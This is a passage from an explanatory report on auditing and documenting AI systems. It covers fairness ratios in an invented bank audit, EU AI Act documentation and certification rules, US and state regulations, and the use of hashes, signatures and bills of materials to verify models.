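The auditor also compares the service's live behaviour with the test results. Over the past three months, the service has approved 45% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B. The ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which fails the 80% rule. In January's test it was 0.51/0.60 = 0.85.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that New York City requires audits of hiring tools to report such ratios. The 80% rule comes from US federal guidelines on hiring, so a lender's result under it doesn't establish that the lender broke the law or that it is fair.

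The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If each group had only 20, approvals of 9 and 12 would give a ratio of 0.75, and the difference of three people could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the gap of 15 percentage points is nearly seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The result also depends on whether the auditor compares approvals or refusals. If the bank approved 90% of one group and 96% of the other, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.94, which is close to equal. But the bank would be refusing 10% of the first group and 4% of the second, so applicants in the first group would be two and a half times as likely to be refused.

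The two groups may also be applying for loans of different sizes. Suppose the bank approves 70% of applications for small loans and 30% of applications for large ones, whichever group the applicant belongs to. If 37.5% of group A's applicants and 75% of group B's want small loans, the overall approval rates are 45% and 60%. For loans of either size, the ratio of the groups' approval rates would be 1. This might show that the model isn't at fault, but the auditor would still want to know why the groups apply for different loans. The bank's staff could be steering people in group A towards large loans that they are unlikely to get.

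The auditor suspects the new code because applicants in group A leave their income blank more often. She runs the three months of applications through the old code, and the approval rates are 50% and 60%, a ratio of 0.83. The new code therefore caused part of the gap. If the bank restores the old code, the service will pass the 80% rule, but the bank will still have to account for the remaining difference of ten percentage points.

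Her report gives the criteria, the tests and a finding on each claim. She found no errors in 60 randomly chosen training records. The accuracy figure and the approval rates in the FactSheet don't describe the current service. Version 3.3 went into use without validation, and the bank has not explained the remaining gap. *Comprehension Audits* suggests a format much like a financial audit's, with an overall opinion, the basis for it, and the most important matters.

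Real reports can be much less detailed. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. The reports often lack details of samples and test conditions that an outsider would need to interpret the results. One stated that every comparison had come out as expected but did not include the data needed to check this. Some audit reports are not made public, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that this makes it harder for auditors to learn from one another's work.

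### What auditors receive, lack and trust

The auditor in the example got nearly everything she asked for, but the 34 AI auditors in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) described a more frustrating job. They worked for 23 organisations in seven countries, and 18 of these organisations audited other companies. Their audits took from a few weeks to more than a year and broadly followed the five stages of Raji and colleagues, but the documents they produced varied from one audit to the next.

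Many client companies had no proper inventory of their models. They struggled to say where their data was, how they had collected it and which models used it, and had kept no record of why developers made particular choices. Auditors also had trouble reaching the people who could answer their questions, and they spent much of their time persuading clients to keep basic records. They could test a model thoroughly only if the client was willing and able to share it.

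Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all were for the client's internal use. Many auditors had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded. Schiff and colleagues also found that the line between auditing and consulting was unclear. Several auditors built models intended to be more accurate or fairer than the client's, and outside firms often hoped for more work from the same client. This may well improve the models, but it makes the auditor less independent.

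For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed a more varied group of 35 practitioners, including journalists, academics and campaigners as well as technology company staff, and heard similar complaints. Companies often left out, or only partly disclosed, how they had sampled their data, where the data came from, which version of the model the auditor was seeing, and why they had made their design decisions. These are largely the lineage facts that Arnold and colleagues had wanted FactSheets to record for auditors.

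Some of these practitioners distrusted any access that the company controlled. One campaigner complained that companies mostly let in people willing to praise the technology. A journalist thought inside access could be a trap, because the company decides how much a visitor sees, and preferred to collect a system's outputs from outside. The PCAOB's ranking supports this preference, because the journalist obtains the evidence directly. But an auditor can't learn from outputs alone which data trained a model, or whether the bank validated an update in February.

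Auditors already have many templates. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and found that nearly half were for setting standards and managing documentation, while only two were for communicating an audit's results.

Even when documents exist, the people checking them may not look closely. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), professionals described compliance processes that focused more on maintaining documentation than on its quality. Employees' bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified, and interviewees doubted the objectivity of auditors whom companies pay for certification. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which argues that auditors need direct access to models, also warns that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. Outsiders have difficulty identifying lenient auditors. Ten experts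 interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that people judge evaluators mainly on informal impressions of their work and reputation.

None of these studies can show what share of companies keep poor records. The samples are small, the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and Schiff and colleagues did their interviews in 2022, before the EU AI Act became law. Still, consultants who depend on companies for work and campaigners who distrust them had much the same complaints about missing records, which makes the complaints more credible.

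*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure meant to make audits depend less on each auditor's own methods. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, a fixed list of questions for each of those people, a rubric for grading the system, and a report template. Auditors examine data, models and test results, and interview staff. Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were favourable, but Kim and colleagues carried out both trials themselves, so the trials don't show whether another team would reach the same findings.

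*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews research on auditing whole AI systems rather than single components. It finds that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be.

### Checking documents with a language model

Checking the paperwork alone can take a long time, especially when several laws apply. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to do this checking. The user describes a system in a model card with 23 sections, which cover topics such as intended uses, data, test results and human oversight. The tool can compare this description with five policies: the EU AI Act, the GDPR, California's consumer privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a Canadian bill.

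PASTA divides each policy into its articles and pairs them with the sections of the card. It skips unrelated pairs, such as the developer's contact details and an article on risk assessment. The language model scores each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation) and explains the score. The user gets summaries, a colour-coded grid of the scores, and a list of problems with suggested fixes.

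Skipping irrelevant pairs cut the number of comparisons from 4,907 to 2,204, a reduction of 55%. The paper gives the reduction as 44.9%, which is the share of comparisons that remained. Financial auditors catch such errors by redoing the arithmetic, a check they call recalculation.

A full run on all five policies took less than two minutes and cost about $3. To test the scores, the researchers had three lawyers rate 324 pairs from the EU AI Act and the California law. The lawyers spent an average of 8.7 hours each. PASTA's violation score was within one point of their median for 94% of the pairs. The rank correlation between PASTA and the lawyers was 0.63, where 1 means they ranked the pairs in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The lawyers agreed only moderately with one another, which limited how closely PASTA could match all of them.

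The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks, because low scores were common and a program that always answered 0 would also have been within a point of the lawyers on many pairs. PASTA tended to underrate the more serious violations, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a compliance check, although the paper calls it conservative. The researchers also tested only the sections to which PASTA had given the highest average violation scores. The test therefore shows little about violations in sections that PASTA had passed, and under the PCAOB's rule on hand-picked items, the results can't be extended to whole model cards.

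In a separate study, 12 AI practitioners used PASTA on their own systems. They took 28 minutes on average to fill in the card, and half of them discovered obligations they hadn't considered. That is a useful result for a small team without a lawyer. An auditor could use such a tool to find gaps in a supplier's documents before reading them closely.

PASTA tests only the description of a system. It doesn't run the model or examine the training data and logs. One participant said they might delete a passage if PASTA flagged it, which could improve the score without changing the system. PASTA also wouldn't have detected the fault in the invented bank's service, because the bank changed its code in February without updating its FactSheet.

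## 2021–2026: documentation duties in law, and certification

Under the 2019 proposal, suppliers could choose whether to issue a FactSheet. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to make documentation mandatory for some systems, and the resulting AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and launches it under its own name. If the system is "high-risk", the provider must write a file called the technical documentation before launch. Lawmakers postponed that duty in July 2026, and as of December 2026 it has not taken effect.

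A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists product safety laws, for example on medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product. The invented bank's loan model would come under Annex III. IBM's object detector probably wouldn't be high-risk when a city uses it to find broken hydrants.

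### What the technical file must contain

Article 11 requires a file that demonstrates the system's compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it. The European Commission's *Article 11*, a consolidated text from July 2026, adds that the provider must keep the file up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, most of which fit the five groups of facts in a FactSheet.

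| FactSheet group | What Annex IV requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose, provider and version; hardware, user interface and instructions for use |
| Basic performance | The metrics and why they suit the system; expected accuracy overall and for particular groups; the test data; test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible |
| Safety | Foreseeable harms and possible discrimination; human oversight; risk management; a plan for monitoring the system after launch |
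| Security | Cybersecurity measures, and how the provider measured robustness |
| Lineage | Development steps, including any bought-in models; the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of data; computing resources; changes over the system's life |

Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data. It also requires a list of the technical standards the provider applied and a copy of its declaration of conformity.

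A supplier could answer a FactSheet question with "Proprietary" because competitors might see the answer. A provider can't withhold information from the technical file for that reason, because the file goes to authorities who must keep it confidential. Customers don't see the file. They get the instructions for use, which must include accuracy figures and known limits, and have to trust that someone has checked these against the full record.

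Annex IV of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, and Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level. Like the 2019 FactSheets questions, Annex IV does not require a margin of error. A provider could therefore complete the entry properly by reporting 95% accuracy from a test on 100 cases.

The Act does more about bought-in components. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The July amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. In 2019, Arnold and colleagues hoped customers' bargaining power would make suppliers disclose this information.

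Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, which the Commission must design. For everyone else, the work could be considerable. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses more than 50 pages to explain the file and how to keep it.

### Logs, and how long to keep them

A technical file describes a system in general, so an investigator needs logs to find out what it did on a particular day. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, which helps people spot risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the systems work. The Act prescribes exact entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a street camera. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the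 result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide which events to log.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file for ten years after launch. Article 19 sets a minimum of only six months for logs, unless another law requires longer. Suppose an employer's system rejects a job applicant in March and she complains in October. The file still exists, but the employer may have lawfully deleted the log in September. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, so the log may still exist when a refused borrower complains.

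Article 18 also doesn't list the model itself among the things to keep, so an investigator may be unable to rerun it.

### The new dates

The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The postponement also moved the dates from which providers must have their documentation.

| Systems or models | Original date | Current date |
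|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models launched before then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

High-risk systems launched before the relevant date, except those meant for public authorities, stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. If one unit of a product was lawfully on the market in time, the maker can go on selling others of the same type and model. A bank that starts using a loan model in November 2027 and doesn't change it would need no file. The omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining on new data is a significant change, which matters a great deal for a model that its owner retrains every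 month. The rule also gives providers a reason to launch systems early and then avoid improving them.

The omnibus also reduced the duties for some products. It moved machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead. The Commission can also limit the Act's duties, including those on documentation and logs, for products whose own safety laws are at least as protective.

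### Who checks the file

For most systems in Annex III, the provider does. Under the procedure in Annex VI, called internal control, the provider

1. checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
2. examines its own technical file to see whether the AI system complies
3. checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring it, match the file.

It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, much as makers of many electrical goods do.

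The procedure in Annex VII involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical file. It gets access to the training and test data and can demand more evidence. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. A system that passes gets a certificate, which lasts up to four years for uses in Annex III. The notified body then returns for periodic audits. This procedure is much closer than internal control to the audit of the invented bank, because someone outside the company may repeat the tests.

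Few Annex III systems will go through assessment by a notified body. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, assigns internal control to seven of the eight areas, so providers of software that grades exams, ranks job applicants, refuses loans or assesses suspects will check their own systems. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, and even their providers can choose internal control if they fully apply European standards that the Commission has recognised for the purpose. This group covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. The imaginary fingerprint lock from the 2019 sample probably wouldn't belong to it, because users present their own fingers to be checked.

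Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own safety law. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying recognised standards, the manufacturer can still do so if it also applies standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The Act's preamble justifies internal control by saying that outside certifiers have little experience with AI beyond product safety, and it describes the limit on outside certification as suited to an initial phase. Arnold and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019. The argument for waiting is reasonable, but certifiers will gain little experience with loan or hiring models if companies are not required to have those models certified externally.

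Unlike a voluntary FactSheet, internal control is legally enforceable. Authorities can demand the file and the datasets, and a large company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. How well this works will depend on how often authorities check. European inspectors tested portable lamps sold under a similar system of self-declaration, and most failed.

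Providers normally choose their own notified body, so they can shop around for a lenient one, as with other auditors. The omnibus partly prevents this for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf, though the provider still pays.

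### What a completed template looks like

Annex IV lists subjects to document but provides no form to fill in. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) turns the list into three open-source templates, for data, models and applications. The record for an application refers to the records of its models, which refer to the records of their data, so each team documents only its own work.

Two of their completed examples come from an online shop that wants to estimate customers' measurements from photos and recommend a size. The first documents a dataset of skin tones that people judged from real customers' photos so that the company could test the system for fairness. The record contains the distribution of skin tones, possible biases of the people who judged them, and suitable uses for the dataset. A reader can quickly see that most of the customers have light skin and infer that the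 system might work less well for customers with darker skin.

The second example covers ALiSNet, a neural network that extracts a customer's silhouette from a front and a side photo. According to the record, it works well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its accuracy differs between body shapes by a statistically significant amount. Even for the body shapes with the worst results, the average error was smaller than a trained person's typical error when taking measurements.

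That entry is good because it names a weakness, indicates how large it is and gives a standard for judging it, which readers of the healthcare team's FactSheets had lacked. Lucaj and colleagues also point out that small errors can grow as they pass through later components. The developer of the size recommender should therefore test the whole system on different body shapes, even though the silhouettes are good enough.

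The third example is a system that monitors a construction site through cameras and sensors and raises an alert when workers lack protective equipment or enter a danger zone. Its record covers the system's purpose, data flows, limits, risks, and the people who must confirm each alert.

Lucaj and colleagues present the templates as sufficient for certifying compliance with the AI Act, but the paper reports no assessment by an authority or a notified body. Two of the three examples document parts of a clothing-size recommender, which isn't on either of the Act's high-risk lists and so wouldn't need a technical file. Lucaj and colleagues admit that documentation this thorough takes time and might be hard to maintain.

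The researchers also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers. Those without a legal background were largely unaware of what the Act requires them to document. Eight worried about having to repeat information across the templates. Two didn't see why they should record hyperparameters, and one found it hard to predict inappropriate uses, as IBM's developers had in 2019. The sample is small, and some participants were recruited through others, but the answers suggest that companies will need much of the extra time they now have.

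### General-purpose models

The documentation duties that already apply in the EU concern general-purpose models, roughly the Act's term for foundation models. Under Article 53, the provider must prepare a technical file for the authorities, a smaller set of facts for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. The first two duties don't apply to free, open-source models unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

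The documentation described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XI* must cover the model's tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also cover the training process and data, the computing power, and known or estimated energy use. The appropriate level of detail depends on the model's size and risks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for these facts. For each item, the form lists who is entitled to it: the AI Office (the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules), national authorities, or companies that build on the model. The form keeps all the facts in one place, whereas Richards and colleagues had proposed a separate template for each kind of reader. It also has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the model file, which could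 have let an auditor of IBM's object detector know which version she was testing.

Companies that sign the code promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years. They should normally respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on their models. The AI Office and national authorities also receive the information only on request, so a completed form may go unread. The code is voluntary. The omnibus notes that following it creates no legal presumption of compliance, although providers can rely on it to show how they comply once the Commission has judged it adequate.

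The form does not have to be public, so the six companies that earned no points for basic model facts in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index can keep withholding those facts from the public while recording them for the AI Office. These records could be very useful to a regulator investigating an accident, though outside researchers gain little from them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

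A company can also seek certification voluntarily. The best-known standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures the organisation uses to develop or operate AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose measures to address them, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. The measures it must consider include technical documentation, event logs and records of where data came from.

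A certification body first reviews the organisation's documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. Auditors look at a sample of records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and covers a stated scope, which may be one department or product line.

The standard sets no minimum accuracy for models, and the certification body doesn't have to run the models. If the invented bank had a certificate, an auditor could discover that version 3.3 went live without validation, against the bank's own rules, but only if they picked the February update from the list of changes. The auditor would not normally rerun the test loans, so they would not find the drop in accuracy.

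ISO 42001 applies to the organisation that makes an AI model, but companies don't always make this clear. When IBM launched its Granite 4.0 language models in October 2025, it called them the first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification. A buyer could easily conclude that someone had certified the models' answers.

The certificate is still useful, because a company preparing for it would have to make an inventory of its models, which many clients of the auditors in Schiff and colleagues' study lacked. It is weaker evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires.

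### American banks, before and after April 2026

American banks had detailed guidance on documenting models seven years before IBM proposed FactSheets. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7 in 2011, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OCC (2011) says a bank's documentation should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions. Banks should also keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired, listing each one's purpose, inputs, restrictions, last update and validation dates. Internal auditors should check that the inventory is complete.

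The guidance warned that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and advised banks to give them incentives to do so. It also said banks should get evidence from vendors about a model's design, tests and limits. Long experience with such guidance probably helps explain why the financial services teams in Hind and colleagues' study wrote such long records.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It cuts the text on documentation from three paragraphs to two sentences. The old text warned that without documentation the management of model risk "will be ineffective", while the new text says that adequate documentation "helps to support" that work. The new guidance sets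 no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The Federal Reserve puts the exclusion in a footnote, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the main points. Both agencies say they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered, so the guidance would cover the invented bank's loan model but not a chatbot that advises borrowers. The agencies expect banks to set controls for excluded systems through their general risk management, and they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

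Supervisors can still examine the excluded systems. A separate OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) covers what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in work such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It has sections on extending model risk management and on documentation and auditability.

### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

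A catastrophic risk under this law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law therefore has little bearing on most of what a FactSheet covers. A developer could comply without publishing error rates for different groups of users.

SB 53 handles secrets better than the FactSheet did. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from a published document, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator may be able to recover the missing facts after an accident. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are also illegal, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

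New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the news site The Paypers, the act will require safety frameworks from developers above the same revenue threshold. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could at least show whether developers do what they have promised. But where developers write their own frameworks, an auditor who checks a company only against its framework may find full compliance even if the framework is weak.

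### New York City's experiment with publication

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race or ethnicity within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants. The audit reports the same kind of ratio that the 80% rule uses, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

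In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer that counts the score as one of several equal factors is exempt, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is withholding a required one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

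Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have been less likely to publish. Suppose 200 employers each use one covered tool, and 60 of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If 14 of the 140 employers with better results publish, and only one of the other 60 does, then 14 of the 15 published audits (93%) report ratios of at least 0.8, although only 70% of the tools reach that level. Employers may also have stopped using tools that did badly, which would be a success for the law. The published reports can't show which of these happened.

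In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two. Few applicants would know that a tool had ranked them, especially if the employer posted no notice.

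The EU's AI Act also lets a provider judge that it is not covered because its system poses no significant risk, despite being used in an Annex III area. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can request the full assessment. The original Act also required the database entry to include a short summary of the reasons, but the omnibus deleted that requirement.

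## 2019–2026: records captured and signed by software

Even when the law requires a company to write documentation, its staff may forget a step or enter a wrong figure. Software can reduce omissions by recording some facts as they arise. It can also sign a record so that readers can detect later changes, but the signature does not show that the record was accurate.

### A shared repository of facts

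Hind and colleagues found that IBM developers had forgotten much about their own models, so they suggested having the development tools report facts. People who work on a model use many tools, such as planning software, risk management systems, and notebooks that combine code with its results. The researchers proposed an open interface through which any of these tools could register a model and post facts about it to a common FactSheet repository, because they thought that replacing all the tools with a single system would put unacceptable limits on how organisations work. The organisation could then use the stored facts to produce FactSheets for different readers, and hide proprietary details from readers without permission to see them.

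Software can capture the version of a dataset, the settings for a training run and many test scores, because it already handles them. It can't determine what a model is for or how someone might misuse it. Only a knowledgeable person can answer the question Hind and colleagues cite from a European checklist, about whether a system could interfere with its users' decisions in unintended ways.

Hind and colleagues also wanted tools that let people add a short note as they work, so that a data scientist who removes 300 rows can record why before she forgets.

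### IBM's commercial FactSheets

In December 2020, Dobrin (2020) announced that IBM would add FactSheets to its commercial software during 2021. Customers would choose which facts to collect, and the software would capture them and produce reports. In an IBM-commissioned survey, 68% of AI professionals at larger companies said their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on documentation. According to BigDATAwire's *A Nutrition Label for AI*, the first version produced PDF reports for data scientists, regulators and experienced analysts. Seth Dobrin, then IBM's chief AI officer, admitted that the reports were a little too difficult for an ordinary business user.

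*Tracking models with AI Factsheets*, IBM's instructions for an older version, describes how the software captures facts about a model. A user creates an entry in an inventory of models and can fill in the model's purpose and attach documents. Once the model is registered, the software adds facts whenever someone updates, deploys or evaluates it. If a developer works in a notebook, capture begins when she starts an IBM program inside it, so her earlier experiments may go unrecorded. The software tracks only models that users add to the inventory. This keeps out samples and abandoned trials, but a team could also leave out a model that matters.

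According to IBM's *AI Factsheets*, which covers version 5.4, customers can no longer install the product separately and must use it within watsonx.governance, IBM's software for managing AI risks and compliance. A factsheet for a machine-learning model can include the source of the training data, deployment details, and measures of quality, fairness and dataset shift. IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* suggests sending factsheets to auditors.

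However, the product has a serious weakness for auditors. A factsheet keeps only the most recent evaluation, according to documentation IBM had online in February 2025. If a company tests a model before launch and again in production, the second result overwrites the first. Hind and colleagues had wanted people to write a FactSheet once and start a new one for every update. If the invented bank had used IBM's product, its factsheet could have contained the live ratio of approval rates, 0.75, but not January's 0.85, and an auditor who read only the factsheet wouldn't have known that the ratio had fallen.

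Overwriting also brings back a weakness of the 2019 proposal, which let a supplier test a model ten times and report only the best result. Automatic capture could prevent this by storing all ten results. If the software keeps only the latest result, a developer can repeat the test until she gets a good one and then stop. A company can avoid the problem by exporting a report after every evaluation, but then the record again depends on people remembering to export it.

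### Hashes, signatures and a log

Suppose the invented bank wants an auditor to be able to confirm in October that she has the same files the bank used in January. In January, the bank would

1. compute a hash of each file: the training data, the training code, the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produced) and the test output
2. list the file names and hashes in one small file
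3. sign the list, using a private key that only the bank has, so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but nobody else can forge it
4. add the signed list to a log that only grows, meaning that people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones.

With SHA-256, a common method, every hash is 64 characters long, however large the file is.

In June, an employee changes one of the 40,000 training rows from "defaulted" to "repaid". In October, the auditor computes the hashes of the files she receives and compares them with January's list. The hashes here are invented and shortened to eight characters.

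| File | Hash on January's list | Hash of the auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4f9c21ab | d03e77c5 |
| Training code | 81b6e0f2 | 81b6e0f2 |
| Weights | c7725d19 | c7725d19 |
| Test output | 0ea94b36 | 0ea94b36 |

The hash of the training data doesn't match the recorded hash. Even slightly different files have completely different hashes, so altering one row is enough to cause a mismatch. Saving the same rows in another file format also causes one. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone which row changed, if any, or why.

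The bank could have made the altered row easy to find by hashing each row, then each pair of row hashes, then each pair of those, and so on up to a single hash, a structure called a Merkle tree. The auditor could then follow the mismatch down from the top and reach the row in at most 16 steps, since 2¹⁶ is more than 40,000.

The employee might instead persuade the bank to sign a new list with the new hash. Everything the auditor received would then match. But January's list would still be in the log with the training data's original hash, and the bank would have to explain the difference.

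The log can use a Merkle tree too, so that any change to an old entry changes the hash at the top. According to *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), this protection depends on someone keeping copies of the top hash outside the log. Otherwise, whoever runs the log could rebuild the whole tree unnoticed. An auditor can confirm that the log contains a particular list without reading all of it, and for a log of a million entries she needs only about 20 hashes.

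These checks prove integrity, which means that the files haven't changed since the bank listed them, but they don't prove that the contents are true. If a clerk had recorded a default as a repayment before January, the training data would still match its hash. An engineer could also type a false score into the test output before anyone hashed it. The four hashes don't prove that the files belong together either, because the bank could train the model on one dataset and list another.

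*Atlas* (2025) describes a system that connects the files. At each step of development, software signs a statement containing hashes of the step's inputs and outputs, and sends it to a log. The cleaned data from one step are the training data for the next, so a reader can trace a model's lineage. The chain cannot be more reliable than the software that makes the statements.

### Signed models and the copies people run

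Developers can already sign their models using a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which is much like the bank's list. One signature covers the hashes of all of a model's files.

Many developers use it with Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, so that they don't have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer or the training software gets a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into a public log, where a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. IBM lets users check its Granite models this way. Google (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee assumes a trustworthy training infrastructure.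 If an intruder changed the model before the company signed it, the altered model would still get a valid signature.

Users also often run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a language model on a home computer, someone compresses it, for example by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. This person often has no connection with the developer. They can sign the compressed version, but the signature proves only who published it. To confirm that the compression was faithful, someone else has to repeat it and get an identical file.

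*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed model files on Hugging Face, of which 198 fitted the study. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the file format has no fields for the compiler, processor type or rounding settings. These details matter because tiny differences in rounding can change the stored weights.

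Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the collections. With only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, a rounding setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Publishers could therefore have made most of the files checkable by recording these details. Alternatively, everyone could use the same rounding setting, which gave identical files on all the machines in the study and worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure.

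### Bills of materials for AI

Programs can read an AI bill of materials, so a company with hundreds of models could search for every model that used a faulty dataset. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as formats for listing the components of ordinary software. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in April 2024. The model section has fields for versions, licences, architecture, training data and settings, computing resources, and known limitations.

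*AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few organisations use these bills, because they don't know about them or lack easy tools, and that two partly incompatible formats confuse developers. It adds that most training platforms don't check which data and code a developer actually used, so a correctly formatted bill can still name the wrong dataset. When Erfan and colleagues validated the bills they had generated for Hugging Face models, they checked that a program could read each file and that the file had the expected sections, but not whether its entries were true.

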